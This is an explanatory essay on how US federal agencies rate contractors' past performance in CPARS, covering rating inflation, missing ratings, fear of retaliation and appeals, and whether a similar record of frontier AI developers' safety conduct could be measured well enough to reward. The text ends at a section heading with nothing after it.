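# Can AI Developers' Safety Records Be Measured Well Enough to Reward?

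## What is a past-performance rating, and what is it used for?

A past-performance rating is a buyer's written judgement of how a supplier did on a contract, kept for use in later decisions. The US federal government produces these ratings under regulation. An official grades the firm on a fixed scale, the firm may reply, and the result goes into a central database, the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS), where other agencies can read it before awarding their own contracts. In fiscal year 2007, federal agencies worked with over 160,000 contractors and committed more than $456 billion, according to *Better Performance Information Needed to Support Agency Contract Award Decisions* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

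The ratings lower the risk of hiring a poor performer again and give firms a reason to do well. The officials who write the procurement rules explained both purposes in a 2009 notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and described future contracts as the reward for good work. The second purpose is relevant to artificial intelligence. A government that wanted AI companies to act more safely could keep a similar record of their safety conduct, meaning what they do to prevent and respond to harm from their AI systems, and favour those with a good record.

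The legal basis of the US system is the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, in which Congress declared a bidder's past performance a relevant factor in awarding contracts and told the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, a White House office, to write guidance. Agencies then built separate databases with different factors and scales. In 2009, GAO found that these differences made it impossible to measure contractors' performance overall. It also estimated that, at the defence and civilian agencies it checked, only 31 percent of the contracts that needed an assessment in fiscal 2007 had one. The government made CPARS the common system in October 2010. The Federal Register rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Documenting Contractor Performance* (2013) then added one set of factors and one five-step scale to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal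 purchasing.

### One contract, from award to rating

Suppose a federal department buys a payroll system from a software firm for $4 million, with two years to build it. Because the price is above the simplified acquisition threshold ($350,000 for most purchases since October 2025), the department must rate the firm's performance at least once a year and again when the work ends. The department decides who drafts the rating. Often this is the project manager or the contracting officer's representative, a technical employee who follows the work day to day, with input from the contracting office, quality staff and the people who use the product. If the department's procedures don't assign the task to anyone, the contracting officer, who has the legal authority to sign and change the contract, is responsible for it.

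The drafter grades several areas separately: technical quality, schedule, cost control, management or business relations, and the use of small subcontractors where the contract calls for it. Cost control is not graded when the price is fixed. The CPARS form also has an area for regulatory compliance and a heading for "other" matters, such as late payment of subcontractors or unpaid taxes. Each grade needs a supporting narrative. The table summarizes the definitions in the 2013 rule and the evidence a rater needs for each grade.

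| Rating | Definition | Evidence the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | Meets the contract's requirements and exceeds many, to the government's benefit; few minor problems, with highly effective corrective action | Several significant events and their benefit (one of great magnitude can suffice); no significant weaknesses |
| Very Good | Meets the requirements and exceeds some, to the government's benefit; some minor problems, with effective corrective action | One significant event and its benefit; no significant weaknesses |
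| Satisfactory | Meets the requirements; some minor problems, with satisfactory corrective action | Only minor problems, or major ones from which the firm recovered without effect on the contract; no significant weaknesses |
| Marginal | Misses some requirements; a serious problem for which the firm has no corrective action yet, or only a weak or partial one | A significant event that the firm had trouble overcoming, its effect on the government, and the notice that told the firm of the deficiency |
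| Unsatisfactory | Misses most requirements, and timely recovery is unlikely; serious problems, with ineffective corrective action | Several such events (one can suffice if grave enough), their effect, and the notices |

Raters judge a firm against its contract. The rule states, as a fundamental principle, that a rater may not give a firm less than Satisfactory merely for doing no more than the contract required. Ratings therefore mostly leave out conduct that the contract does not cover. An agency that rates a chatbot supplier this way learns whether the product arrived on time and worked, but not whether the supplier tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, unless the contract required it.

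The definitions leave much to the rater's judgement. Exceptional allows "few" minor problems and Very Good allows "some". When one commenter on the draft rule asked for numbers instead, the rule-writers replied that they saw no issue. Another commenter complained that regional offices of the same agency set different standards for the top grade, and a third expected ratings to remain inconsistent despite the common definitions because the judgement is still subjective. Poor grades, which are rare, also require more evidence. A rater who wants to give a Marginal should be able to point to a deficiency letter or report from the time of the problem, while a Satisfactory needs no such document.

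When the draft is ready, CPARS notifies the firm. The 2013 rule gave firms at least 30 days to comment, and an amendment the following year cut this to 14. If the firm disputes the rating, someone above the contracting officer reviews it, but the agency makes the final decision. The file includes the rating, the firm's reply and any review comments. One respondent told the rule-writers that 30 percent of its initial ratings had contained errors that led to substantive changes on appeal. This is weak evidence about ratings in general, because the firm was describing its own cases and arguing to keep the appeals process. If the figure is anywhere near typical, though, many first drafts contain significant errors. Agencies use a finished rating for three years after the work ends, or six for construction and architect-engineer contracts.

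### What agencies do with a rating

Agencies use the ratings mainly in source selection, the process of comparing bids and choosing a winner. Suppose the payroll firm now bids $4.2 million to build a benefits website for another agency, and a rival bids $4 million. The agency's solicitation has already listed the factors it will weigh and how they rank against price. Its officials look up both firms, pick out past contracts similar to the new one in size, scope and complexity, and consider how recent the ratings are and whether they are improving or declining. If the payroll firm has a series of Very Good ratings and the rival a series of Marginal ones, the agency may decide that the payroll firm is worth the extra $200,000.

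Agencies have broad discretion over how much weight to give past performance. GAO examined 62 solicitations from fiscal years 2007 and 2008 and found that past performance ranked first, or tied for first, among the factors other than cost in 38 percent of them. Yet many of the 121 contracting officials GAO met said that technical approach or cost usually determined the award, and past performance rarely did. The officials doubted that the ratings were objective and found it hard to judge how closely an old contract resembled a new one. GAO's sample does not represent all federal contracts and predates the standard scale, so it cannot show how much ratings count today. It does show that a rating system can exist for years, with agencies legally required to consult it, and still determine few awards.

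The responsibility determination is a separate, yes-or-no check. Before award, the agency decides whether the chosen firm is able and honest enough to do the work, without comparing it to other bidders. The agency considers past performance along with the firm's finances, capacity and integrity. Some of the evidence is in a separate file, to which contracting officers must report events such as a termination for default within three days. Passing this check does not guarantee that a firm wins the competition, and a firm that wins on its ratings can still fail the check if it is close to insolvency. Debarment, a formal and time-limited ban on receiving government contracts, is a further step with its own procedure.

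A newcomer has no ratings. The 1994 act forbids agencies to judge such a bidder favourably or unfavourably on past performance, and agencies must explain in the solicitation how they will evaluate past performance. Neutral treatment puts the newcomer ahead of a rival with many Marginal ratings but behind one with many Exceptional ratings. The newcomer can narrow that gap by citing similar work for state and local governments or private customers.

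Congress recently went further for defence purchases. Section 824 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department to issue guidance on accepting references from commercial contracts (Barbee-Garrett, Lynch and colleagues, 2025, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The guidance must also cover "alternative methods of evaluation other than past performance" for requirements with little or no precedent. Both provisions suit AI companies, which often have many private customers but a short history of federal contracting.

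### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 an executive order set off a rewrite of the whole FAR. Agencies adopted new text without waiting for formal rulemaking by using "class deviations", standing instructions to use a substitute for the published regulation. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42* (Koses, 2025) set out the changes for the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, effective November 3, 2025. The Defense Department followed on March 16, 2026, with *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (Department of War, 2026).

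The rating rules moved from subpart 42.15 to subpart 42.11, and some of their substance also changed. Raters must now document items that the old text only suggested they document. The old text described past-performance information as relevant "for future source selection purposes", which the new text shortens to "for future purposes". Koses reads this as a signal that officials may use ratings at any stage of a purchase. The change partly reflects existing practice, because the 2013 rule already directed contracting officers to consider ratings before exercising an option to extend a contract.

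Raters used to mark every evaluation "Source Selection Information". Under the new text, only ratings on contracts awarded before April 1, 2026 should carry that mark. Most ratings come a year into a contract or at its end, so few unmarked ones can exist yet.

The missing label probably does not open the ratings to the public. The 2013 rule barred release to anyone but government personnel and the rated firm for as long as the rating could inform an award. Its reasons were that disclosure could hurt the firm's competitive position and the government's commercial interests, and neither depends on a label. Congress also made an exception for past-performance reviews when it ordered the public posting of the government's contractor-integrity database in 2010, and Koses lists the statute behind that database among those the overhaul retains. The memo describes wider use inside government and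 announces no public access. The missing label may slightly weaken one of the arguments for withholding a rating from someone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.

None of this is settled regulation yet, so the final wording on ratings could still differ from what agencies now use. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed permanent rules in June. The list of parts in Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not include Part 42, which contains the rating rules. The second batch, issued on September 18, does not include it either, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, which counted eight of twelve planned rulemakings under way.

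### From contractors to AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These companies commonly publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for (such as helping someone make a biological weapon) and what they will do if they find them. They usually also publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. These documents are the obvious source for a safety record, a dated and comparable account of one developer's safety conduct over several years. However, the developer being judged writes them, whereas a customer writes a CPARS rating.

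Before a government attaches money to a score built from such material, the score has to pass four tests.

Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on different occasions, give the same conduct the same score. If two regional offices disagree about what Exceptional means, a bonus for an Exceptional rating depends partly on which office did the rating.

Validity is how well a score reflects the safety conduct it is meant to measure and predicts later conduct. The page count of a system card is reliable, since everyone who counts the pages will get the same number, but it may not be valid, because a developer can write a long card about a model it barely tested.

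A score also needs discriminating power, meaning that it separates better performers from worse ones. If nearly every firm gets the same good grade, nearly every firm gets the reward, and a firm gains nothing by improving.

The last test is resistance to gaming. Gaming means raising a score without improving the conduct it is supposed to measure. Unlike the other tests, this one depends on the reward, because a measure can be accurate for years when nothing is at stake and become misleading as soon as it affects who wins a contract.

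A score can be reliable, valid and able to discriminate between developers, yet still fail on gaming. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government scores each developer by the share of outside safety reports it fixes within 90 days. Two clerks with the same log would reach the same number, so the score is reliable. Suppose also that developers with higher scores have had fewer serious incidents later, and that scores range from 30 to 95 percent. The score is then valid and discriminates between developers. Now the government gives preference in contracts to any developer above 80 percent. One company has received 100 reports and fixed 60 of them on time. It reclassifies 30 of the 40 unfixed reports as "feature requests", which do not count. Its score rises from 60 percent to 86 percent (60 out of 70), so it qualifies for the preference without fixing any more reports.

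This did not show up in the past data because the government collected them when no company had a reason to reclassify anything. The same score might have worked well enough in a published league table, where companies have less reason to manipulate it. How far a score can be relied on therefore depends partly on how much a developer stands to gain by manipulating it.

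## Why do so few contractors get poor ratings?

Fewer than 2 percent of contractors received a Marginal or Unsatisfactory rating in any year from 2015 to 2022, according to *CPARS Ratings and Trends (2023)* by HigherGov, a company that sells data on government contracting. CPARS publishes only running totals since the system began, so HigherGov subtracted each year's totals from the next year's to get annual figures.

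People in contracting usually attribute the small number of poor ratings to inflation, but they use the word for three separate problems. Officials sometimes never write the rating. They sometimes give an acceptable grade to work that deserved a poor one, which is rating inflation in the strict sense. Average grades may also rise from year to year. A system can have one of these problems without the others, so fixing one may not fix the rest.

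### Missing ratings

Missing ratings can hide poor performers even when every rating on file is accurate. Suppose 100 contracts end in a year, and 10 went badly enough to deserve a Marginal rating. Officials rate 81 of the 90 good ones but only 2 of the 10 bad ones, because a bad rating means more work and an argument with the firm. The database then holds 83 ratings, of which 2 are Marginal, so the failure rate appears to be 2.4 percent instead of 10 percent.

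GAO estimated that the US system had only 31 percent of the ratings it should have had for fiscal 2007. Coverage varied widely between agencies, with the Air Force at 47 percent and the Department of Homeland Security at 13 percent. For orders placed through the General Services Administration's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, Homeland Security assessed about 5 percent and NASA none. Some officials told GAO they believed the General Services Administration was collecting that information, but that agency said it was the buyers' job.

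At the time, no government-wide rule required officials to record terminations for default in the shared database. The Army gave a $280 million munitions contract to a firm that had already defaulted on several others, and the firm then defaulted on that one too. The contracting officer told GAO that the earlier defaults would have been a factor in the decision if the information had been available.

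Later figures mostly measure lateness rather than coverage. *The Efficacy of the Government's Use of Past Performance Information* (Hawkins, 2014) cites CPARS's own statistics, in which overdue assessments rose from 5.3 percent of those required in 2007 to 10.1 percent in 2010. But a February 2008 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, summarised by GAO, found that 68 percent of defence contracts above $5 million had overdue reports. Part of the gap may come from contracts not yet entered in the system, since it would not count them as late. The inspector general found that officials had registered 39 percent of the contracts more than a year late.

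Congress then ordered the Defense Department and the council that writes the FAR to develop strategies for getting timely, accurate and complete reports (Congressional Research Service, 2015). At the end of fiscal 2022, HigherGov counted 49,638 overdue evaluations, roughly five months of output for agencies that were completing about 120,000 a year. Many of these were left over from earlier years, so the backlog cannot be converted into a compliance rate comparable to GAO's 31 percent. Coverage has probably improved a good deal since 2007, but a survey by the consulting firm GovConRx and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy found agencies still writing ratings late or not at all, Federal News Network reported.

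### Few grades below Satisfactory

HigherGov found that in many of the areas officials assess, more than half of the grades are Satisfactory and nearly all the others are higher. Officials rarely use the two lowest of the five grades in these areas.

The rarity of poor ratings does not prove that the grades are too high. Agencies try to screen out weak firms before award, and a firm that gets a deficiency letter in March may earn a Satisfactory by fixing the problem before its rating is due in December. To establish inflation, someone would have to compare the ratings with independent evidence of how the contracts went. Hawkins wrote in 2014 that GAO and others had suggested ratings were inflated, but that the degree of inflation was unknown.

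The inspector general's audit comes closest to such a check. For 82 percent of the large defence contracts, the written narratives lacked enough detail to show that the ratings were credible. An unsupported Very Good may still be correct, so the audit is not evidence that ratings were too high. But an official at another agency who read the file two years later could not have told whether the rating was correct.

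Even if every grade is accurate, such a lopsided split limits what the grades can tell a buyer. Information theory puts a number on the limit. If a share *p* of firms fail, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If half of all firms fail, H is 1. If 2 percent fail, each failure is a surprise worth 5.64 bits, but it turns up only twice in a hundred ratings. Each pass is worth 0.03 bits, because the buyer expected it anyway. The average is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits.

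When only 2 percent of firms fail, a pass-fail rating rarely helps a buyer choose between two bidders. If two randomly chosen firms have one rating each, the chance that one passed and the other failed is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4 percent. The other 96 percent of the time, the ratings give the buyer no reason to prefer either firm. If half of firms failed, the two ratings would differ half the time.

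The full scale conveys more information than pass-or-fail. Suppose 55 percent of grades are Satisfactory, 30 percent Very Good, 13 percent Exceptional and 2 percent lower. A grade then carries about 1.5 bits, out of a possible 2.3 if all five grades were equally common. Nearly all of this information comes from distinctions among acceptable firms, so it is useful only if raters draw those distinctions consistently, which the loose definitions make doubtful. Careless or biased rating reduces the information, so all these figures are upper limits. With this distribution, a bonus for every firm without a poor rating would go to 98 percent of firms.

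### Have ratings risen over time?

CPARS grades fell for a long time, rather than rising every year as in typical grade inflation. HigherGov found that Exceptional and Very Good ratings declined for over a decade, and that the decline slowed or reversed in many areas only in fiscal 2021 and 2022. GovConRx, which tracks the ratings separately, also found that Satisfactory grades rose and the top grades fell over a five-year period.

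HigherGov suggests that the method of award explains the pattern, but the timing doesn't fit well. After the budget cuts of 2012, agencies more often bought from the cheapest bidder whose offer was technically acceptable, and a firm that wins on price has little reason to aim above Satisfactory. New rules limited this practice at the Defense Department in fiscal 2020 and at civilian agencies in fiscal 2021, and grades then recovered. However, the decline had lasted more than ten years by 2021, so it must have started before 2012. HigherGov also points out that many rated contracts run three to five years, so most of the work graded in 2021 and 2022 was probably done under contracts older than the new rules.

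Paperwork may be a better explanation than generosity. A Satisfactory rating requires the least evidence, so an overworked official who wants to finish the form has a reason to avoid both ends of the scale. This is a conjecture, but it would explain both the shortage of poor ratings and the long fall in top ones, whereas generosity would explain only the shortage of poor ratings.

### What a low grade costs the rater

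Suppose the payroll firm from the earlier example delivers its first module four months late, and the project manager thinks it deserves a Marginal rating for schedule.

The project manager must first work out whose fault the delay was, since the department may have changed its requirements halfway through. Over half of the contracting managers GAO met said that raters have trouble separating problems the contractor caused from problems the government caused. If nobody sent the firm a deficiency letter at the time, the case for a Marginal rating is weak. The contract may also be too vague to support a low rating. One official told Hawkins about work that had disappointed the office, "but we couldn't ding them on it", because the contract set no standard for it.

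The draft then goes up the office for approval. Another of Hawkins's interviewees counted about three layers of review before the firm saw anything. The firm can then dispute the grade, which triggers the higher-level review. If it is still unhappy, it can file a claim and then appeal to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Meanwhile, the project manager has to keep working with the firm to get the rest of the payroll system built. GAO heard that fear of damaging relations with a contractor can influence ratings, particularly where few other firms could do the work. Some officials also told GAO of a tendency to "water down" an assessment if they expected the firm to contest it.

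A Satisfactory rating avoids almost all of this. The harm falls on another agency, which may hire the firm two years later with no warning of the delays, and the project manager will probably never hear about it.

Hawkins interviewed seven program managers and one contracting officer about how they rate contractors in practice. Seven of the eight officials commented on accuracy, and all seven said that ratings were too often inaccurate. Some were reluctant to rate a firm below Satisfactory because that could shut it out of future government work, or because they thought it unfair to do so over one failure in a long contract. Staff turnover also made ratings less accurate. One official, newly put in charge of a program, had to rate a contractor whose work he had not followed. He drafted a rating, sent it to the firm, and planned to forward it if the firm was content. He later admitted that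 he could not have backed up some of what he wrote.

The interviews also showed that the prospect of a dispute can have the opposite effect and lead an office to document its grades better. In one division, managers worried about disputes and therefore demanded evidence for every grade, typically four examples. A program manager elsewhere had marked a contractor down in a couple of areas without any dispute, because the office had been giving the firm feedback several times a week and had the data. Better documentation seems most likely where someone has time for it, but time is scarce, as Hawkins puts the average evaluation at nearly two person-weeks of work.

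Eight interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. If one official in a random sample of eight reported letting the contractor approve its own rating, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all officials who do so would run from 0.3 to 53 percent. This sample was not random, because Hawkins drew it from personal contacts in one military service, in aerospace and information technology. One of the eight had written only a single evaluation.

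A larger study from the same year is consistent with this account. Black, Henley and Clute (2014), in *Determining the Value of Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System (CPARS) Narratives*, analysed 715 reports on Army service contracts and interviewed contracting staff. From the interviews, they concluded that reports on unsuccessful contracts were more reliable and comprehensive than other reports. One would expect this if officials have to defend low grades against challenges but not higher ones. It may also mean that officials who lack evidence of failure decide against a low grade, so that only well-documented failures reach the database.

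### Should firms lose the right to a review?

Steve Kelman, a Harvard professor who headed the Office of Federal Procurement Policy when past performance entered the FAR in 1995, blames the higher-level review. In a 2016 column for the trade magazine FCW, he argued that an official who gives a bad rating can expect to spend "tens of hours" defending it to a superior, so it is easier to give a high one. Ratings then vary too little to separate one bidder from another, and the officials who choose contractors stop relying on them. Raters notice that nobody uses their work and put less effort into it, which makes the ratings even less useful. Kelman would abolish the review and let firms post their own version of events beside the rating, which 1990s technology did not allow.

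The spiral is plausible, and it matches what officials told GAO about how rarely past performance decides an award. However, Kelman's evidence for the review's role comes mainly from his own experience and a discussion in which several contracting officials said the review undermined honesty. The review has existed since the system began, so there are no earlier ratings to compare. He also concedes that other causes would remain without the review. Some officials find giving bad news painful, contract management is short of staff, and some raters fear that a contractor's failure will reflect badly on them.

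Abolishing the review would have drawbacks too. Appeals can correct real errors in first drafts, as one firm told the rule-writers in 2013, and Hawkins's interviews suggest that raters occasionally use a low grade to punish a firm. If a firm can only post a rebuttal next to a mistaken rating, the next buyer has to decide whom to believe. Agencies could get some of the benefit of abolishing the review at less risk by keeping it and assigning someone other than the rater to handle it. In Kelman's account, the hours raters spend on appeals discourage candour, and a firm only needs someone competent to look at its complaint.

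### Recording only negative events

In 2025 both chambers of Congress proposed a more radical change for defence contracts. Their versions of the fiscal 2026 defence bill would have dropped positive and neutral assessments from CPARS and kept only "negative performance events". According to SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, the Senate's list of events included defective products, late deliveries, defective pricing, false claims, breaches of safety rules and significant cybersecurity failures. The House version grouped events into five broad categories, including failures in software and information technology and failures in maintenance and logistics.

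Contracting officers would have entered the events, and a formula would have turned them into a score, adjusted for the firm's number of transactions and the dollar value of its contracts. The adjustment matters because large firms have more chances to fail. Leaving dollar value aside, suppose a large firm has 4 events in 200 transactions and a small one has 1 in 10. The large firm has more failures, but its failure rate is lower, at 2 per 100 transactions compared with 10 per 100.

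Congress dropped the idea from the act that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, the law firm PilieroMazza noted. The idea also seems absent from the fiscal 2027 bills that the two armed services committees reported on June 15, 2026. The tables of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026) list no section on contractor ratings or negative events under acquisition policy. A related provision could still be in a broader section, such as the House's on "best value" or the Senate's on accountability and training, and the two chambers could add one while they reconcile their bills.

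The proposal had advantages. It would have eliminated the Satisfactory rating, so a rater could not have obscured a missed delivery with a middling grade. The formula would have treated every contractor alike, and officials would not have had to write narratives about firms that did their job. With a reliable record of defaults, the Army would also have had warning about its munitions supplier.

But a person would still have had to decide that an event belonged in the record. Representative Elise Stefanik's House amendment covered only events with a "material impact" on the contract or the government's interests, and gave officers 30 days to document an event after verifying it, according to Edwards (2025), in *Congress Eyes 'Negative-Only' Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*. Firms could challenge the entries. Under this system, the project manager with the late payroll module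 would face much the same choice as before. Someone would have to judge whether four months' delay was material and whether the firm or the department caused it. Logging the delay would invite a challenge, and there would be no penalty for leaving it out or never quite finishing the verification.

Officials would therefore have felt the pressure that now produces generous grades when deciding whether to log an event, and its effect would have been harder to see. When an official fails to write a CPARS evaluation today, the system can count it as overdue. Under a negative-only system, a contract with no entries could mean either that the firm did well or that nobody recorded what went wrong. Small firms' scores would also have depended heavily on single decisions. If the contracting officer leaves out the small firm's one event in the example above, its rate falls from 10 per 100, which looks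 much worse than the large firm's, to a perfect zero.

Such a record also could not have rewarded good work, because the best a firm could achieve is an empty file, which an adequate competitor could have too. Most of the information in the present scale lies in the distinctions between Satisfactory, Very Good and Exceptional, and the proposal would have given that up to get better information about a small number of failures. That may be sensible for an agency that mainly wants to avoid bad suppliers, but it is less well suited to a government that wants to give firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

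The change would have removed more inflation for some types of events than for others. An auditor can find late deliveries on every contract, even where the officer recorded nothing, by comparing the due date with the receiving log. The House category of failures "related to innovation" has no such log, so an auditor couldn't detect an omission. The same difference would apply to AI developers. An outsider can check whether a company published a system card on the day it released a model, but a near-miss inside the company enters the record only if an employee reports it.

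## Who fears retaliation, and what protects them?

The official who rates a federal contractor can hurt the firm with a low grade, and the firm can hurt the official by disputing it. Either may therefore keep quiet about something the other did wrong.

In the payroll example, the department asks the firm for an extra reporting module that isn't in the contract and offers no money for it. The firm could build the module and file a claim for $60,000. If it has a two-in-three chance of winning, the claim is worth about $40,000, ignoring legal fees. But its annual rating is due in two months, and it expects a Marginal to cost it $500,000 in profit on later contracts. Filing loses money on average if it raises the chance of a Marginal by more than 8 percentage points (40,000 ÷ 500,000). A mild suspicion of retaliation is therefore enough to deter the firm, even if nobody threatens it.

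There is little evidence on how often firms give in. Hawkins found that some officials used ratings as a threat during a contract, or as revenge after it went badly. The revenge he describes was for poor work, not for claims or protests. Threats were most common where the government was locked in to one supplier and had little other bargaining power. But Hawkins interviewed only officials, so his study doesn't show how many firms dropped a claim. PilieroMazza, which represents contractors, warns against using CPARS to "strong-arm contractors", though it cites no cases.

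Ratings are also meant to work partly as a threat. One of Hawkins's officials called them "a great tool" for motivating a contractor, and four of the six who commented agreed that they motivate firms. But an official who can use the threat of a bad rating to get a late module delivered can also use it to get extra modules built without paying for them.

Officials also fear more than the time a dispute takes. One told Hawkins about a colleague who spent about three days on the stand after a bidder protested an agency's evaluation of past performance, though the agency won. The same official thought ratings would lose their value if they became "a legal fear".

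### The ban on punishing claims and protests

The clearest protection for firms is a one-page memo from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy. In *Protests, Claims, and Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) as Factors in Past Performance*, Styles (2002) told agencies that they must not consider a firm's protests, claims, or use of mediation and similar methods when they rate it or award a contract. An agency may not lower a firm's rating for filing a claim or raise it for not filing one. Because ratings are comparative, a bonus for firms that did not complain would put those that did at a disadvantage.

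The memo's weakness is that it bans a motive, which a rater doesn't have to write down. The FAR's *Subpart 42.15* (2026), the codified text that agencies have been replacing through class deviations, lists "reasonable and cooperative behavior" among the things a firm's record may include. A manager who resents a claim can therefore call the firm uncooperative. The subpart's rating factors and definitions don't mention claims or protests, and the memo has no penalty or complaint procedure, only a request that senior officials emphasize the point to their staff.

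A resentful rater can also retaliate more safely by giving a firm that earned a Very Good a Satisfactory instead of a Marginal. The firm would have to prove both that it deserved better and that the rater lowered its grade because of the claim. Poor grades are so rare that this one step is often the only difference between two bidders' grades.

Congress has meanwhile created a financial penalty for one kind of protest. A firm that already holds a contract can gain by protesting the award of the next one, because the protest often freezes the new award and the agency extends the old contract. Section 875 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, as PilieroMazza describes it, tells the Defense Department to let contracting officers withhold up to 5 percent of payments to such a firm. The firm forfeits the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lack of any reasonable legal or factual basis. This penalty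 may discourage some legitimate protests too, but it is much less dangerous than an agency's grudge. The firm knows beforehand what triggers the penalty and how large it can be, and GAO, rather than the agency, decides whether the protest was baseless.

### Reply, review and appeal

A firm's right to comment on its rating gives it limited protection, because source-selection officials can see the rating before a dispute over it is settled. Under the FAR text, they can see it no later than 14 days after the firm is notified, whether or not the firm has replied. The agency adds later comments and the result of any review when they arrive. Kelly and Mezynski (2017), in *Sparring with CPARS*, advise firms with a bid pending to ask the buying agency to wait for the review, but the agency can refuse.

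The reviewer usually works in the same contracting organisation as the official who wrote the rating, only one level up. A firm that still disputes the rating can file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The claim has to be a separate document, because the Court of Federal Claims held in 2010 that comments made during the rating process don't automatically count as one. The firm has six years to file, according to Miller & Chevalier's *CPARS Ratings Matter! Challenge Negative Ones Before They Hurt You* (2024). If the contracting officer rejects the claim, the firm can go to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or to the court within 12 months.

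A board can find a rating improper, nullify it and instruct the agency to follow the rules and write a fair one. It can also point out factual errors. It can't order the agency to give a particular grade, so a firm may win its appeal and get the same Marginal rating again with a better explanation. A firm that loses a contract because of a mistaken rating generally can't use a bid protest to relitigate the rating and overturn the award.

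Two decisions from 2025 show how much room this leaves to the agency. In the first, St. Michael's Inc. challenged three ratings from the Defense Logistics Agency, which had marked it down for not maintaining the staffing levels it had proposed. The firm argued that its fixed-price orders didn't require any particular staffing and that the gaps hadn't harmed the agency. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled for the agency in January. According to PilieroMazza, the Board treated a CPARS rating as the agency's opinion of the firm's performance. Under the official guidance, ratings should rest on objective facts, but there are no rigid criteria for each grade and subjective judgement is expressly allowed. The Board also found the appeal moot, because the ratings had expired and the agency could no longer change them.

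In the second case, SLSCO had a contract with the Army Corps of Engineers to build 46 miles of border fencing in New Mexico. Environmental litigation delayed the work, and the Corps ended the contract in 2021 for its own convenience. In its report on the first year, the Corps had rated the firm Marginal in every area. It withdrew that report after the firm objected, then issued a single report on both years, with ratings that were still mostly Marginal or worse. SLSCO complained that the new report came too late for the firm to fix anything and didn't account for delays that the Corps itself had imposed.

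The Court of Federal Claims dismissed the case in June. PilieroMazza explains that a firm complaining of a late rating must show a substantial chance that a timely rating would have changed the outcome. That is hard to show, since the firm never got the early warning it would have acted on. The court also held that the rating rules were not part of SLSCO's contract, so the Corps had no contractual duty to give the company a rating, "fair or otherwise".

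Firms do better when a judge can check the error. In October 2024 the Armed Services Board ruled for a Greek contractor whose Romanian branch had done the work, because the Army Corps had filed the ratings under the Greek parent. Miller & Chevalier also describe a firm that waited more than five years to file its claim. The agency agreed to raise every Unsatisfactory to Satisfactory, then found that CPARS had already archived the reports. The agency said changing them was no longer practical.

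Firms can rarely recover damages either. In the construction firm Sungwoo's case, the Armed Services Board accepted that it could hear a claim for damages over an arbitrary rating, but it found "[o]verwhelming record evidence" that the firm had performed badly. Even a firm with a better case generally can't recover the profit on future contracts it failed to win, PilieroMazza notes. That lost profit is most of what a bad rating costs a firm.

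These limits make retaliation nearly impossible to prove in court. The payroll firm would have to show that its grade had no reasonable basis, or meet the high bar for bad faith, while the agency need only show that an official could honestly have held that opinion. Stricter review would help the firm but make officials even warier of giving low grades. PilieroMazza's proposals raise the same problem. It wants a neutral panel to replace the reviewer, and disputed ratings to stay hidden for up to 30 or 45 days while the parties argue. A neutral panel would probably make ratings fairer without making officials much less candid, but hiding disputed ratings would give every firm with a pending bid a reason to dispute its rating.

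### What happened when eBay and Airbnb made retaliation harder

Online marketplaces have tried to prevent retaliation by changing who rates whom, and when. Buyers and sellers on eBay could once give each other negative ratings. Sellers could wait for the buyer's rating and, if it was negative, retaliate with one of their own, so unhappy buyers had a reason to say nothing. In May 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

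Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, studied how buyers' satisfaction changed after eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. To avoid ratings distorted by fear of retaliation, they used a second set that eBay showed only as averages, which kept sellers from tracing a low score to one buyer. Satisfaction rose significantly after the change, especially with sellers who had scored poorly before it. Sellers didn't leave the market at a higher rate, so the researchers concluded that the poor ones had improved their behaviour. The rise was small in absolute terms because the averages were already near the top of a five-point scale. The study compares ratings before and after the change without a control group, and eBay changed other rules for sellers that year.

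Guests and hosts on Airbnb review each other, and the site used to publish each review as soon as it came in. In a 2014 experiment, Airbnb randomly assigned some hosts to a new system that hid both reviews until each side had written one or the time for reviewing had run out, so neither side could react to the other's review. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that under the new system guests reviewed about 2 percent more often and hosts about 10 percent more often. Retaliation and the trading of compliments both fell, and guests gave a percent or two fewer five-star ratings. It found no evidence that the more candid reviews steered guests away from worse hosts.

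The Airbnb result is the better evidence on candour, and the effect is small. Fear of retaliation was evidently only a minor cause of high ratings there. Guests who have met their host may dislike being harsh, and changing the timing of reviews won't change that. The eBay result is more encouraging about conduct, but the study's design is weaker.

Federal ratings already resemble eBay's after 2008, since contractors don't grade agencies in CPARS. Contractors can still retaliate in other ways, over a relationship that lasts for years. Hiding reviews for two weeks removes most of the opportunity for a guest and a host to retaliate, because they usually don't deal with each other again. But the payroll firm and its project manager will still be working together long after the rating appears.

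### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

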